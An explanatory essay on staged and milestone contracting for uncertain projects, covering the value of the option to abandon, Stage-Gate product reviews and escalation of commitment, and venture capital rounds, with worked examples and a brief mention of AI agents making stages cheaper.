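# Staged and milestone contracting for uncertain projects

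## What a staged contract is and what the right to stop is worth

A staged contract splits a project of uncertain cost and outcome into phases, and the funder commits to one phase at a time. At the end of each phase, the funder reviews the results and decides whether to pay for the next. Venture capital funds work this way when they finance young companies, as do drug makers taking compounds through clinical trials and governments buying research and spacecraft. Funders hope that staging keeps uncertain work bounded at every step, but how well it can do so is an open question, especially when the worker is an AI system.

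In economics, the *principal* authorises and pays for the work, and the *agent* does it. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The principal and agent rarely want exactly the same thing, and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. *Moral hazard* is the agent's ability to act in its own interest where the principal cannot see or verify its conduct.

### One fixed price, or an open bill

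A single fixed price serves both sides when the work is well understood. A buyer ordering five hundred desks can describe a desk, and the maker knows roughly what one costs and bears the loss if its estimate is wrong. Research and much engineering are harder to specify in advance. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, note that long projects often require steps that nobody anticipated, and they treat progress as gradual learning about how much work remains. If neither side can list the steps, they are agreeing a price for something they have not defined. A careful bidder raises the price to cover surprises, while a less careful or shrewder one bids low and asks for more when the specification has to change.

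Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modeled this problem using facts about private construction. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to hold costs down, but every later change to the design requires costly renegotiation. The buyer can reduce the number of changes by specifying more at the start, but that also costs money. In their model, the case for a cost-plus contract, under which the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, gets stronger as the project gets more complex.

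Reimbursement also has a drawback, because a contractor that recovers whatever it spends has little reason to spend less. In response to this problem, a US executive order of April 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed price the default for federal purchases. Officials must now justify any other kind of contract in writing, and above certain values the head of the agency must approve it. Research and the pre-production development of major systems are exempt from that approval. Under the detailed purchasing rules, *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers may reimburse costs only where they cannot define the requirement, or estimate its cost, well enough for a fixed price. When they do reimburse costs, they set a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless an official agrees to more.

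The open bill is therefore seldom completely open. The deeper problem with both arrangements is that the principal decides about the whole project on the first day, when it knows least. Even professionals can judge projects poorly at that point. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, describe internal records from one large and successful venture capital firm, whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. Those scores had a correlation of 0.1 with how the companies eventually did.

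### Stages, gates, milestones and tranches

In a staged contract, the principal postpones the large decision by dividing the project into *stages*, each a phase of work with its own budget, scope and end point. A *gate* is a review after a stage, at which the principal continues, changes, pauses or stops the project. A *milestone* is a result, named in advance, that triggers a payment or the next stage, such as a working prototype or a patent filing. A *tranche* is one instalment of the total funding. The principal's *bounded commitment* is a cap on what it has promised to spend or authorise before the next gate. The parties can still price stages differently, for example by agreeing a fixed price for one and reimbursing costs in another.

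The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, is an example of staged contracting. It aims to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. In Stage A, a firm can receive up to $1 million to describe such a machine and a plausible path to it. Stage B offers up to $15 million for a development plan, including the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In Stage C, worth up to $300 million, the firm works with the government to check that the machine would run as designed. The first Stage A lasted six months and involved 16 companies, according to *DARPA’s quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), and two more firms joined from an earlier programme. DARPA reopened Stage A to new firms in March 2026, as it announced in *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate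 hype from reality* (2026). By October, two firms were in Stage A, seven in Stage B and six in Stage C.

When a firm reaches Stage C after completing both earlier stages, DARPA has risked at most $16 million on it out of a possible $316 million, or about 5%. The agency openly acknowledges that no participant might succeed, which would be an unusual statement in a fixed-price order for a computer.

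When a firm finishes a stage, DARPA takes it off the list of active participants until it awards the firm a new contract. This resembles what Bienz and Hirsch call *round financing* in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (2005), where the parties negotiate each new tranche when the project needs it and may end up agreeing on no further money. Under *milestone financing*, the first contract obliges the investor to pay later tranches if the company meets agreed conditions, such as reaching a certain revenue or filing a certain number of patents.

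The choice between them affects who is exposed to *hold-up*, in which one side uses the other's sunk investment to force better terms in a renegotiation. A founder who has put three years into a company and has no other source of funds is exposed at every new round, and milestone financing protects the founder by settling the terms early. An agent whose personal skills the project depends on can also hold up the principal by demanding more once the principal's money is spent. Bienz and Hirsch give protection against this as one reason to stage at all, because small early tranches leave the principal with less to lose at any one moment. But milestone financing only works if there are results the parties can define years ahead and later enforce, and for really novel work such results may not exist.

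The *option to abandon* is the right, but not the obligation, to stop paying once new information has arrived. The principal holds this option at every gate under round financing, but only when the agent misses the milestone under milestone financing.

### A project worth −20, or 52

How much the option is worth depends on what the principal learns before using it. Take a project that costs 100 and pays 400 with probability 0.2, and otherwise pays nothing. If the principal must fund the whole of it now, the expected value is

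0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20,

and the principal should decline.

Now suppose that the first 10 of the 100 pays for a test that separates good projects from bad ones without error, and that the principal spends the other 90 only after a pass. The value becomes

0.2 × (400 − 90) − 10 = 52.

The improvement of 72 comes entirely from the 90 that the principal no longer spends in the 80% of cases where the project is bad. The project's cost to complete and its chance of success are unchanged.

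Real tests make mistakes, and there are two kinds. A *false pass* is a decision to continue a project that should have been stopped. *Premature termination* means stopping a project whose expected value from that point on was still positive. Say the test passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Then the value is

0.2 × 0.9 × 310 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 55.8 − 14.4 − 10 = 31.4.

That is still well worth having. But if the test still passes 90% of good projects and also passes 80% of bad ones, the middle term grows from 14.4 to 57.6 and the value falls to −11.8.

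| Funding | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Expected spending | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 at once | no test | no test | 100 | −20 |
| 10, then 90 after a pass | 100% | 0% | 28 | 52 |
| 10, then 90 after a pass | 90% | 20% | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| 10, then 90 after a pass | 90% | 80% | 83.8 | −11.8 |

If 90% of good projects pass the gate, the plan breaks even at a false-pass rate of 45.8 ÷ 72, or about 64%. In all three staged rows, the principal commits only 10 before the gate, and the three contracts could have identical written terms. Staging creates value only if the gates separate good projects from bad ones, and a cap on each stage is not evidence that they do.

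In the last row, 80% of bad projects pass, so a pass raises the chance that the project is good from 20% to only about 22%. Continuing is then worth 22% of 400, or about 88, which is less than the 90 still to pay. A principal who knew this would stop even after a pass and lose 10, or would never have started. The figure of −11.8 applies to a principal who trusts the test, or who has signed a milestone contract and must pay after any pass. If the false-pass rate is between about 64% and 77.5%, starting is a mistake, but once the principal has spent the 10, it is right to continue after a pass.

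A gate can be valuable even if most of the projects that pass it fail. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the case of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so that funding it outright loses $1 million on average. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of good news, after which the odds of success are 10%, and otherwise shows that the venture has no chance. The experiment is worth up to $8.9 million, because good news leads to an investment with an expected profit of $89 million and bad news saves the $11 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that an experiment's value depends on what it costs and on how much the venture's estimated worth after good news differs from its estimated worth after bad news.

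Both examples treat the error rates as fixed. In practice, the agent often knows what the gate will examine and can work on making the project look good there instead of making it succeed. Economists call this *window dressing*.

### The option view of research funding

The simplest case is a test followed by a single decision. In a long research project, the principal learns continually and could stop at any point, so the value of the next step depends on every later chance to stop. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when the principal should keep paying. They had prepared a first version for the US Department of Energy (Roberts and Weitzman, 1979).

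In their model costs accrue as the project moves along and nobody can recover them. The benefit arrives only if the project reaches the end, and each step shifts the estimate of that benefit up or down while narrowing the uncertainty around it. The principal should continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²).

Here C is the expected cost from now to completion, μ is the benefit the principal currently expects on completion, and σ is the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures the uncertainty that further work will remove. Y is an auxiliary variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over values above μ, and it rises with both μ and σ.

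Suppose the remaining cost is 100. With no uncertainty, the principal should continue only if the expected benefit is at least 100, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a standard deviation of 100, the cutoff drops to about 30. With a standard deviation of 200, it drops to about −104, so the principal should pay for the next step of even some projects that it expects would do harm if it completed them regardless of what it learns. The principal is paying for the chance of very good news, and can stop if the news does not come. In general, the cutoff falls below zero once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

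For the same reason, when the principal can choose the order of work, it should start with the stages that resolve the most uncertainty per unit of cost. Roberts and Weitzman's example is the seismic test in oil exploration. The test doesn't increase the amount of oil in the ground, but it costs much less than a rig and may show that a rig is not worth building.

The formula is simple because Roberts and Weitzman assume that estimates of the benefit follow a normal distribution, that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the principal reviews the project continuously. The model excludes sudden breakthroughs. It also has no agent, which is arguably a more important limitation.

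[Correction: the last sentence above slips into the first person and should read: "More important, the model contains no agent at all."]

The formula assumes that the principal sees the evidence as it arrives, undistorted and at no extra cost, so it is best read as the value of the right to stop under good conditions.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the rule to the debate among American officials, after the 1973 oil embargo, over a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. They thought the officials should instead ask whether the fuels looked promising enough to justify further investigation. They assumed $10 billion of subsidies, enough for three to five full-sized plants, and guessed that building the plants would remove $10 of standard deviation from the estimated cost per barrel. On those figures, it made sense to start as long as the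 fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil.

The gap in 1980 was $14, so the programme was not worth starting if the gap stayed constant. It became worthwhile with modest growth in the real price of oil, above 1.5% or 3.2% a year depending on how closely synfuel costs followed it. The three economists favoured starting only if the government would drop the programme after a disaster, and also if expectations merely stayed the same for some time. That second condition looks hard for any government to keep. The inputs were also rough, since the $10 figure came from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists. A side calculation is more useful for designing gates, because it shows that the tolerable premium fell by more than half when the government had only one chance to stop, after paying out all the subsidies.

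### Money, time, the goal and effects on the world

In all these calculations, the principal's exposure is a sum of money. A stage may limit the money the agent spends, the time it takes, the goal it pursues, and the effects of its work on the world. A cap on money does not by itself limit the other three.

Lost time is the easiest to see of the losses that a contract's price leaves out. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Bajari and Lewis studied highway repair in California, where slow work delays commuters even when the price of the job is known exactly. Some highway departments have therefore given contractors explicit incentives to finish sooner.

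Federal contracts treat the goal and the budget separately. Under the completion form in *FAR Overhaul*, the contractor must deliver a specified end product, and if the work costs more than the estimate, the government may add money without raising the fee. Under the term form, the contractor works at an agreed level for an agreed period on a task described only in general terms. An agent with a goal defined this loosely can stay within budget and still spend all of it on the wrong thing. The agent may also take hidden risks to finish faster, which Bonatti and colleagues include in their model.

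A project's effects on the world can be far out of proportion to its spending. The synfuel plants threatened local air and water, wilderness, and small towns that would have had to absorb a sudden boom. Weitzman and colleagues included those harms in the cost of each barrel, separately from the subsidy, because limiting the subsidy to $10 billion did not limit the harms. The disproportion can be even greater for an AI agent, since each of its actions may cost almost nothing.

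A *bounded task* is work whose goal, resources, time and permitted effects are all limited. In the project that costs 100, the principal will spend at most 10 before the gate, but could lose more than that unless the task's goal, time and permitted effects are also limited.

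## Company product development with go/kill reviews

Many manufacturers stage their own development projects much as DARPA stages its quantum contracts, but the principal and the agent work for the same company. The principal is the senior managers who hold the budget, and the agent is the project team that does the work. No contract with the team obliges the managers to keep paying, so they can abandon a project at every review. Their record gives a fair idea of how readily people use the option to abandon.

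The best-known system is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, developed in the 1980s. Cooper (2026) recalls in *Stage-Gate®* that he studied how successful project teams at some leading companies got products to market and wrote down what they did as a playbook, which a handful of those companies then tried. Engineers already had phased reviews. NASA had developed its own in the 1960s and checked between phases whether the project was ready to move on. By Cooper's account, NASA's reviewers did not decide whether the project was still worth its cost, and his gates added that decision.

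### From idea to launch

A full Stage-Gate process has five stages, with a gate before each. Before the first gate, the company gathers ideas from customers, suppliers and its own researchers.

| Gate | What the team brings | Stage that a "go" pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An idea | Concept: quick desk research on the market and the technology |
| 2 | A concept, with a first view of its appeal and feasibility | Business case: customer research, technical studies, financial analysis |
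| 3 | A business case with a product definition, financial projections and a plan | Development: detailed design, prototypes, some customer tests |
| 4 | A working prototype | Testing: field trials, trial production, checks on the marketing plan |
| 5 | Evidence that the product works, that customers will accept it and that the company can make it | Launch: full production and sales, then a review of the results |

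The early stages are cheap, and serious spending starts after Gate 3. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, where the bets get larger as the players see more cards.

The *gatekeepers* who make these decisions are senior managers from different departments who control the staff and money that the next stage needs. On larger projects, the business's leadership team often makes the decisions at Gates 3, 4 and 5 itself. The gatekeepers judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and, separately, whether it is still a good investment. Bergmann and Smolnik's *Structuring and managing the new product development process* describes a further division of the criteria into those a project must meet and those it should meet. The should-meet criteria help managers rank the project against others.

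*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) lists the possible outcomes of a review. A *go* approves the plan for the next stage, its resources and the date of the next gate. A *kill* ends all work and spending on the project. Gatekeepers put a project on *hold* if it is good enough but the timing is wrong or better projects need the same people. They *recycle* it if the team's deliverables are missing or substandard, and the team has to try again. Some companies also use a *conditional go*, which depends on later events or on the team completing certain actions.

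### Who uses it, and does it work?

Cooper reports that 88% of US firms developing new products used some form of Stage-Gate by 2010, and that about 54% of firms worldwide use it or something similar. The first figure comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), a benchmarking organisation. In a 2011 survey with APQC, Cooper and Edgett found that nearly three-quarters of companies had a formal process of any kind. Adoption figures depend on whom the researchers ask and what they count.

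That 2011 survey is also the best-known evidence that the method works. It covered 211 businesses, with median sales of $1 billion, whose managers had answered an e-mail sent to APQC members and a Product Development Institute mailing list. Cooper and Edgett asked respondents to rate their own business from 0 to 10 on the profitability of new products relative to research spending, on sales against objectives and on profits against objectives. The 12.9% of businesses classed as "best performers" scored at least 7 on two of these scales and at least 4 on the third. The worst performers, 17.4% of the sample, scored 3 or less on at least two.

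Among the best performers, 90% had a clearly defined development process, against 44.4% of the worst. The gap was wider for written go/kill criteria, which 85% of the best had and about a quarter of the worst. Both groups seem to have been small. The published percentages fit 20 best performers and 27 worst, which would mean that 18 of the best and 12 of the worst had a defined process.

The results are correlations, which could arise even if gates improved nothing. Successful businesses may have more time and money for orderly procedures. The same person described the process and rated the results, so a manager who was happy with one may have rated the other generously. Cooper and Edgett also have a commercial interest in the answer. Cooper was president of the Product Development Institute, whose mailing list supplied some of the respondents, and Edgett was its chief executive and a co-founder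 of Stage-Gate International. Their conclusion that a robust process "is in itself a best practice" goes further than this design can support.

The Product Development & Management Association (PDMA), which has surveyed companies five times since 1990, has found less favorable results. *Best practices in new product development and innovation* (Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues) reports the latest survey, which covered 651 firms in 37 countries in 2021. Between 1990 and 2012, the share of firms with a formal process rose from 54.5% to 68.2%, while the share of new products that firms counted as successes rose from 58% to 61%. The success rate was 59.6% in 2021. If better gates were weeding out many more bad projects, it would probably have risen more.

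But this evidence is also weak, because the firms set their own definitions of success and the mix of firms changed so much that Knudsen and colleagues advise caution in comparing the surveys. They did find that products, at least the more innovative kinds, reached the market faster. No single practice explained which firms did best in any of the five survey rounds.

### Why gates seldom kill

In about half the businesses Cooper and Edgett studied, gate meetings were mostly project updates and did not produce decisions. Gatekeepers often missed the meetings, and only 37.3% of respondents said that gatekeepers usually made high-quality contributions.

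In an article on overloaded development pipelines, Cooper writes that gatekeepers rarely kill projects, and that many firms never intended to kill a project once it was under way. He blames company politics, executive sponsors, enthusiasm, money already in the budget and reasoning from sunk costs. He also describes "hollow" go decisions, in which managers approve a project without assigning anyone to it. Because these approvals seem to use no resources, managers can approve any number of projects, and the people doing the work end up spread across all of them. A project can also stay on schedule and within budget after its market has gone, so Cooper thinks managers should track its expected value as well.

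Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, reviewed how the former handset maker Sony Ericsson funded its projects. Early on, uncertainty was too high for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Information that could have done so became easier to get later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and reluctant to revise the case. When somebody did revise a business case downwards, the project attracted more attention from the organisation, which seems to have made stopping it less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern at a second company.

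The business case comes from people who want the project to continue, so they have a reason to exaggerate. One respondent at a consumer products firm told Cooper and Edgett that teams often set over-ambitious sales targets to get funding approved. Sincere forecasts can also be wrong. The study *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* linked overconfidence among decision makers to a higher likelihood of overforecasting sales. Gatekeepers who see only the forecast cannot easily tell a deliberately exaggerated number from an overconfident one, and either can lead them to pass a project they should have killed.

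### Experiments on escalation of commitment

Managers sometimes continue a project after new information clearly shows that it should end. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested it on senior executives, who had to decide whether to continue with a new product after a failed launch. Between 45% and 100% of them continued, depending on the condition. In the control condition, 14 of 41 did. The researchers also gave the financial information for this decision to 20 academic experts, all of whom chose to stop.

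They then tried five decision aids. Giving executives better information did not help much. Neither did having them write their own stopping rule at launch, which some then ignored. Committing them in advance to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new decision maker worked marginally better still. None of the aids reduced persistence to the level of the control condition.

In a follow-up, *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) looked for the cause. Their 142 participants, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, read a case about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for trucks. Some made the launch decision themselves and were promised a fast track to senior management if the product succeeded. Others only gave an anonymous opinion to a boss who made the decision, then worked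 on something else. Everyone later learned that over the first two years the market had grown faster than expected, but the valve's share of it was much too low because of a production problem that nobody could fix. An analyst's report showed that continuing was worth less than the guaranteed cash from selling the equipment.

The researchers excluded 12 people who had decided against the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 (52%) continued. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, as earlier theories of saving face would suggest. But once the researchers controlled for what participants now believed about the product, having made that decision no longer had a statistically significant effect. Continuing depended instead on the optimism participants had formed at the start, which affected how they interpreted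 the bad news. They also changed their minds about which facts were important, giving more weight to the market factors that had turned out well.

A new decision maker who has already read and believed the original business case may well make the same mistake, since participants with little involvement but a good first impression behaved like those who had launched the product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend someone with no prior beliefs about the project. They also caution that theirs is a single laboratory study. Its participants had a report showing that they should stop, whereas gatekeepers at Sony Ericsson were unlikely to get one.

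Later research found an exception to the advice to change the decision maker. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial information as real options, which treat an investment as including a later choice about whether to continue. Decision makers who saw the project this way from the start took later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. In that setting, it was better to keep the same person. Companies may therefore benefit from treating the first go decision as buying an option.

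The type of product probably matters too. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers make go/no-go decisions at each stage of a hypothetical project for either an innovative or an incremental product. Managers tended to be more committed to the innovative projects and often kept investing in them when they were failing. If that holds in real companies, gates are least reliable for the uncertain projects that most need them. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* reports an experiment in which experienced practitioners were prompted either to reason carefully or to follow their intuition before making gate decisions. Those who reasoned carefully escalated their commitment less.

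Some firms do drop projects. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms which drop projects during development run more of them, tend to make funding decisions in sequence, have dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. This evidence is also correlational, but a plausible explanation is that when many projects need the same engineers, a manager can see how much of their time the weak ones take up. Cooper describes a company whose 16 major projects needed the equivalent of 60.7 full-time people when it had 26. After ranking the projects, the company put ten on hold.

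### Always one stage from the end

Even unbiased gatekeepers can overspend badly if they look at one stage at a time. For example, a team might forecast at the first gate that one more stage, costing 20, will finish the project and produce a payoff of 30. The gatekeepers approve it. The stage ends without the payoff, and the team returns with the same forecast.

| Gate | Already spent | Forecast gain from continuing | Result for the whole project if the forecast comes true |
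| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 20 | +10 | −10 |
| 3 | 40 | +10 | −30 |
| 4 | 60 | +10 | −50 |
| 5 | 80 | +10 | −70 |

If the forecast is sound, every go decision is correct, because the money already spent cannot be recovered and spending another 20 returns 30. After five stages the project has cost 100. The company kept to the cap of 20 at every stage, but the cap did not limit the total.

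Cooper's measure of a project's health, the Productivity Index, misses this problem if managers look only at its current value. The index divides the project's expected net value by its remaining cost, and correctly ignores sunk costs. Here it equals 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, at every gate. However, Cooper plots the index over time against the original forecast. In a healthy project it should rise as the remaining work shrinks, so a flat index means the project is not getting closer to completion.

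The 80 already spent by Gate 5 should not influence the decision, but the four failed forecasts should. Let *p* be the probability that the next stage really is the last. Continuing is worthwhile only if

30*p* − 20 > 0, or *p* > 2/3.

Suppose that, in the company's experience, four out of five such forecasts have come true, and that the gatekeepers add each new miss to this tally. After *k* misses, their estimate is

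*p* = 4 ÷ (5 + *k*).

At the first gate *p* is 80%, and the expected gain is 4. After one miss *p* is exactly 2/3, and the expected gain from continuing is zero. After two misses *p* is about 57% and continuing has an expected loss of 2.9, so the gatekeepers should stop by then, having spent at most 40. Weitzman and colleagues proposed a similar stopping condition for the synfuel programme. The rule is uncomfortable to apply because the next stage is still more likely than not to succeed when the gatekeepers stop.

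A company can get the same result more simply by capping the total. With a cap of 40, the project gets two stages and then ends, whatever the team says about the third. But the forecast at that point again shows a gain of 10, so anyone who believes it has a good reason to raise the cap. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on information technology projects that found a "completion effect", in which finishing the project replaces making money as the goal. A cap is therefore weak if the project's own sponsors can lift it. In the 1997 experiment, too, rules that executives wrote for themselves had little effect. A cap or stopping rule is more likely to hold if someone else sets it before work begins, and if lifting it requires approval from a person who has not been following the project.

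Total caps also lead to mistakes. *Get fat fast* examines projects whose workload is usually underestimated at the start, and whether Stage-Gate leads companies to drop some that could have succeeded. A cap based on the first estimate would make companies drop such projects more often. Companies that know the final costs of comparable past projects can base the cap on those instead. Cooper's "red flags" can help between gates. The project leader must immediately report overspending, delays or a fall in expected sales, and managers may then call an emergency gate meeting.

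### Gates when prototypes are cheap

In *Stage-Gate Agentic*, Cooper (2025) argues that AI has changed the economics of the whole process. He expects AI agents to prepare a business case in hours or days, when it used to take a team weeks. A gate meeting may then cost more than the work it authorises, and he quotes a manager who likened this to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search". He proposes cutting the process to three stages and three gates. People would still make the important decisions, especially the commitment to full development and the launch.

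Cooper and Zhao (2026) go further in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*. They argue that because companies can now prototype and test in days, gatekeepers should give a conditional go unless there is a good reason not to proceed, and spend most of the meeting on the next experiment. They support this by claiming that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, which they call worse than a coin toss. The comparison is misleading, because a gate can be well worth having even if most of the projects that pass it fail. Their stronger point is that teams often put their effort into slide decks and rehearsals for the gate instead of learning from customers.

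They also acknowledge the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project moves from one short round of work to the next and nobody seriously reconsiders it. They propose a dashboard that shows each project's value and prospects daily, so that gatekeepers can step in when the numbers get worse, but they could find no existing product that does this for product development. A dashboard would also have trouble catching a project that is always one stage from the end, because its numbers never get worse.

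By the same arithmetic, the argument for a default go is right when AI makes a stage much cheaper. If the cost of a stage falls from 20 to 2 and the payoff stays at 30, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 15, instead of above 2 in 3. Long debates about such a small bet waste time. The argument is much weaker for field trials, factories and launches, which Cooper expects AI to speed up less.

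Cheap stages can still cost more in total. Gatekeepers who start from the same record of four correct forecasts in five, and count misses the same way, would now continue until they had seen 55 misses. If the project is impossible, they would lose 110, compared with at most 40 with the expensive stages. A company that makes "go" the default therefore needs a cap on total spending more than it did before.

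## Venture capital paid in rounds

Venture capital investors pay for one phase of a start-up's work at a time. When the money runs out, the company closes unless someone agrees to a new contract, so the investors can stop the project by doing nothing. Inside a large company, by contrast, a project usually continues until a manager cancels it, which managers seldom do.

Start-ups accept these terms partly because few can borrow. Lenders want assets they can seize or cash flows they can predict, and the economist Parry points out that young companies with little revenue have trouble offering either. Venture capitalists instead buy shares in a company and cover its losses in the hope that it becomes very valuable.

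### How the rounds work

*The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) reports that about two-thirds of American venture capital firms were limited partnerships, in which pension funds, insurance companies and other institutions put up the money and the venture capitalists invested it. A venture capitalist is therefore a principal to founders and an agent to its own investors, who have no say in the daily business. The partnership's limited life and rules requiring it to pay out its gains give those investors some protection.

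A venture capital partnership invests in companies at fairly well-defined stages of their development. A stock-purchase agreement sets the amount and timing of the investment, the information the founders must supply and the make-up of the board. Under round financing, the agreement does not set the price of the next round.

Suppose an investor pays $2 million for 20% of a new company, which values the company at $10 million and leaves the founder with 80%. The prototype works, and a year later a new investor pays $10 million for 25%, which values the company at $40 million. The founder's share has fallen to 60% (this is called *dilution*), but its value on paper has risen from $8 million to $24 million. If the prototype had disappointed, the same $10 million might have bought half the company, leaving the founder with 40% of $20 million. Or nobody might have made an offer, which can also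 happen to a sound company when investors are short of money.

A venture capital gate has a range of outcomes that a product review lacks, because the investor can continue on terms that are worse for the founder. The founder knows this while doing the work before the gate.

### Why the founder wants to go on

Suppose the next round costs $10 million and gives the company a 5% chance of being worth $100 million and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. The expected value of going on is $5 million, less than the round costs, so the investor should stop. But if the founder would keep 30% of the company, she can expect $1.5 million from going on and nothing from closing.

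The founder would also choose to continue if the $10 million were already in the company's bank account. Venture capitalists usually hold convertible preferred shares, which give them first claim on whatever is left if the company closes, so handing the money back would benefit only the investors. *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005) argues that founders cannot be left to decide whether to continue, because they are usually happy to go on spending someone else's money while there is any chance of success.

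Founders may also care about things other than the value of their shares. *Staged financing of start-ups* (Witt and Brachtendorf, 2006) lists high salaries, independence, fun, experience that helps a later career, and the chance to pursue a technical hobby. A founder can enjoy all of these at a company that will never make money.

When the existing investors refuse to fund another round, the company usually closes, because other investors take the refusal as bad news from people who know the business well. *Pulling the Plug* (2018), a study of venture capital investments, found that venture capital firms differ in how readily they end failing projects, and attributed part of the difference in their long-run performance to this. Stopping is easier when funding ends unless investors agree to renew it, but someone still has to resist the founder's case for one more round.

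### Do investors stage more where they see less?

If investors use rounds to control moral hazard, they should pay in smaller and more frequent instalments where founders are harder to watch, or where a failed company leaves less to sell. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this on a random sample of 794 American companies that raised money in 2,134 rounds between 1961 and 1992, or about 2.7 each. He looked at the size and number of rounds and the time between them.

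Nobody can measure moral hazard directly, so Gompers used three ratios for each company's industry as proxies. The first was the share of tangible assets in total assets. Investors can sell machines and buildings after a failure, but they may recover little from a half-developed idea. The second was the market-to-book ratio, which compares companies' stock market value with the value of their assets in the accounts. A high ratio means much of the value lies in future opportunities, over which a founder has a lot of discretion. The third measured spending on research and development, since research tends to produce specialised assets that are worth less to anyone else.

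As Gompers expected, companies raised money at shorter intervals in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher market-to-book ratios and more research. He interpreted each new round as a time when investors collect information and may drop a company that has little chance of going public.

These results fit the moral hazard explanation, but they would also fit if every founder were honest. Industries with a lot of research and few machines are also more uncertain, which makes the option to abandon a project worth more, as in Roberts and Weitzman's model, which has no agent. Industry averages also don't distinguish careful founders from reckless ones in the same business.

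Distance between investor and company gives a cleaner comparison because it makes the company harder to visit without making its technology more uncertain. *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors farther from a company used more rounds, spaced them closer together and put less money into each. The data covered about 10,000 start-ups between 1980 and 2005, according to the magazine item *VCs Can't Make Up For Distance*.

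Other work suggests that investors stage their funding less when they have another source of information or trust. Ding (2018), in *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors who shared an entrepreneur's ethnicity used fewer, larger rounds with more time between them. The effect was stronger when the two were in different cities. Liu and Tian (2021), in *Do Venture Capital Investors Learn from Public Markets?*, found less staging when stock market prices carried more information. This second result should have little to do with founders' honesty, and it suggests that investors also use rounds to learn about the market. That would give them a reason to stage even if they could watch every founder closely.

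### Does staging help the company?

Tian also found that companies whose investors paid in more rounds were more likely to go public, performed better in the year they did so and were more likely to survive afterwards, but only when the investor was far away.

Counting rounds is an imperfect way to measure staging because the count depends on the company's progress as well as the investors' plan. A company gets another round only if it meets its targets, so one that fails may appear in the data as having had only one round, even though its investors staged the funding as they intended.

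Tian used *instrumental variables* to separate them. This method requires an outside factor that changes how much investors stage but affects the company's success in no other way. The researcher then uses only the variation in staging that this factor explains. Tian's findings held under this test and when he measured the investor's closeness in several other ways. The method depends on the assumption that the outside factor affects success only through staging, which the data cannot fully prove. But the difference between near and distant companies is some further evidence for his interpretation, because if extra rounds were merely a sign of success, they should have been a sign of it in nearby companies too.

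More rounds are not always better. Kang, Li and Oh (2020), in *Venture Capital Coordination in Syndicates, Corporate Monitoring, and Firm Performance*, studied groups of venture capitalists who invest in the same company. When the members were located close to one another, they staged their funding less, and their companies were more likely to be sold successfully or listed on the stock market. Close neighbours can presumably coordinate their oversight more easily. If so, rounds are partly an expensive substitute for watching the company.

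In 2002, Witt and Brachtendorf sent a questionnaire to 834 German companies that had raised money from outside investors, and used the answers of 89. Each round took an average of 68 working days of top managers' time and €35,000 in cash. The companies had raised 2.7 rounds on average, the same as in Gompers's sample, so the typical management team had spent about 180 working days raising money instead of building the company. In a model by Roth, of Stanford's business school, money paid upfront lets a company operate more efficiently, but the investor gives up the value of waiting.

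### A German survey that points elsewhere

Witt and Brachtendorf ran the German survey mainly to find out which of several explanations best predicted the number of rounds. They measured the risk of opportunistic founders by asking about the private goals listed above, and the risk of unqualified founders by the team's years of experience. They also asked how fierce competition was, how fast technology changed and how costly the founders found each round.

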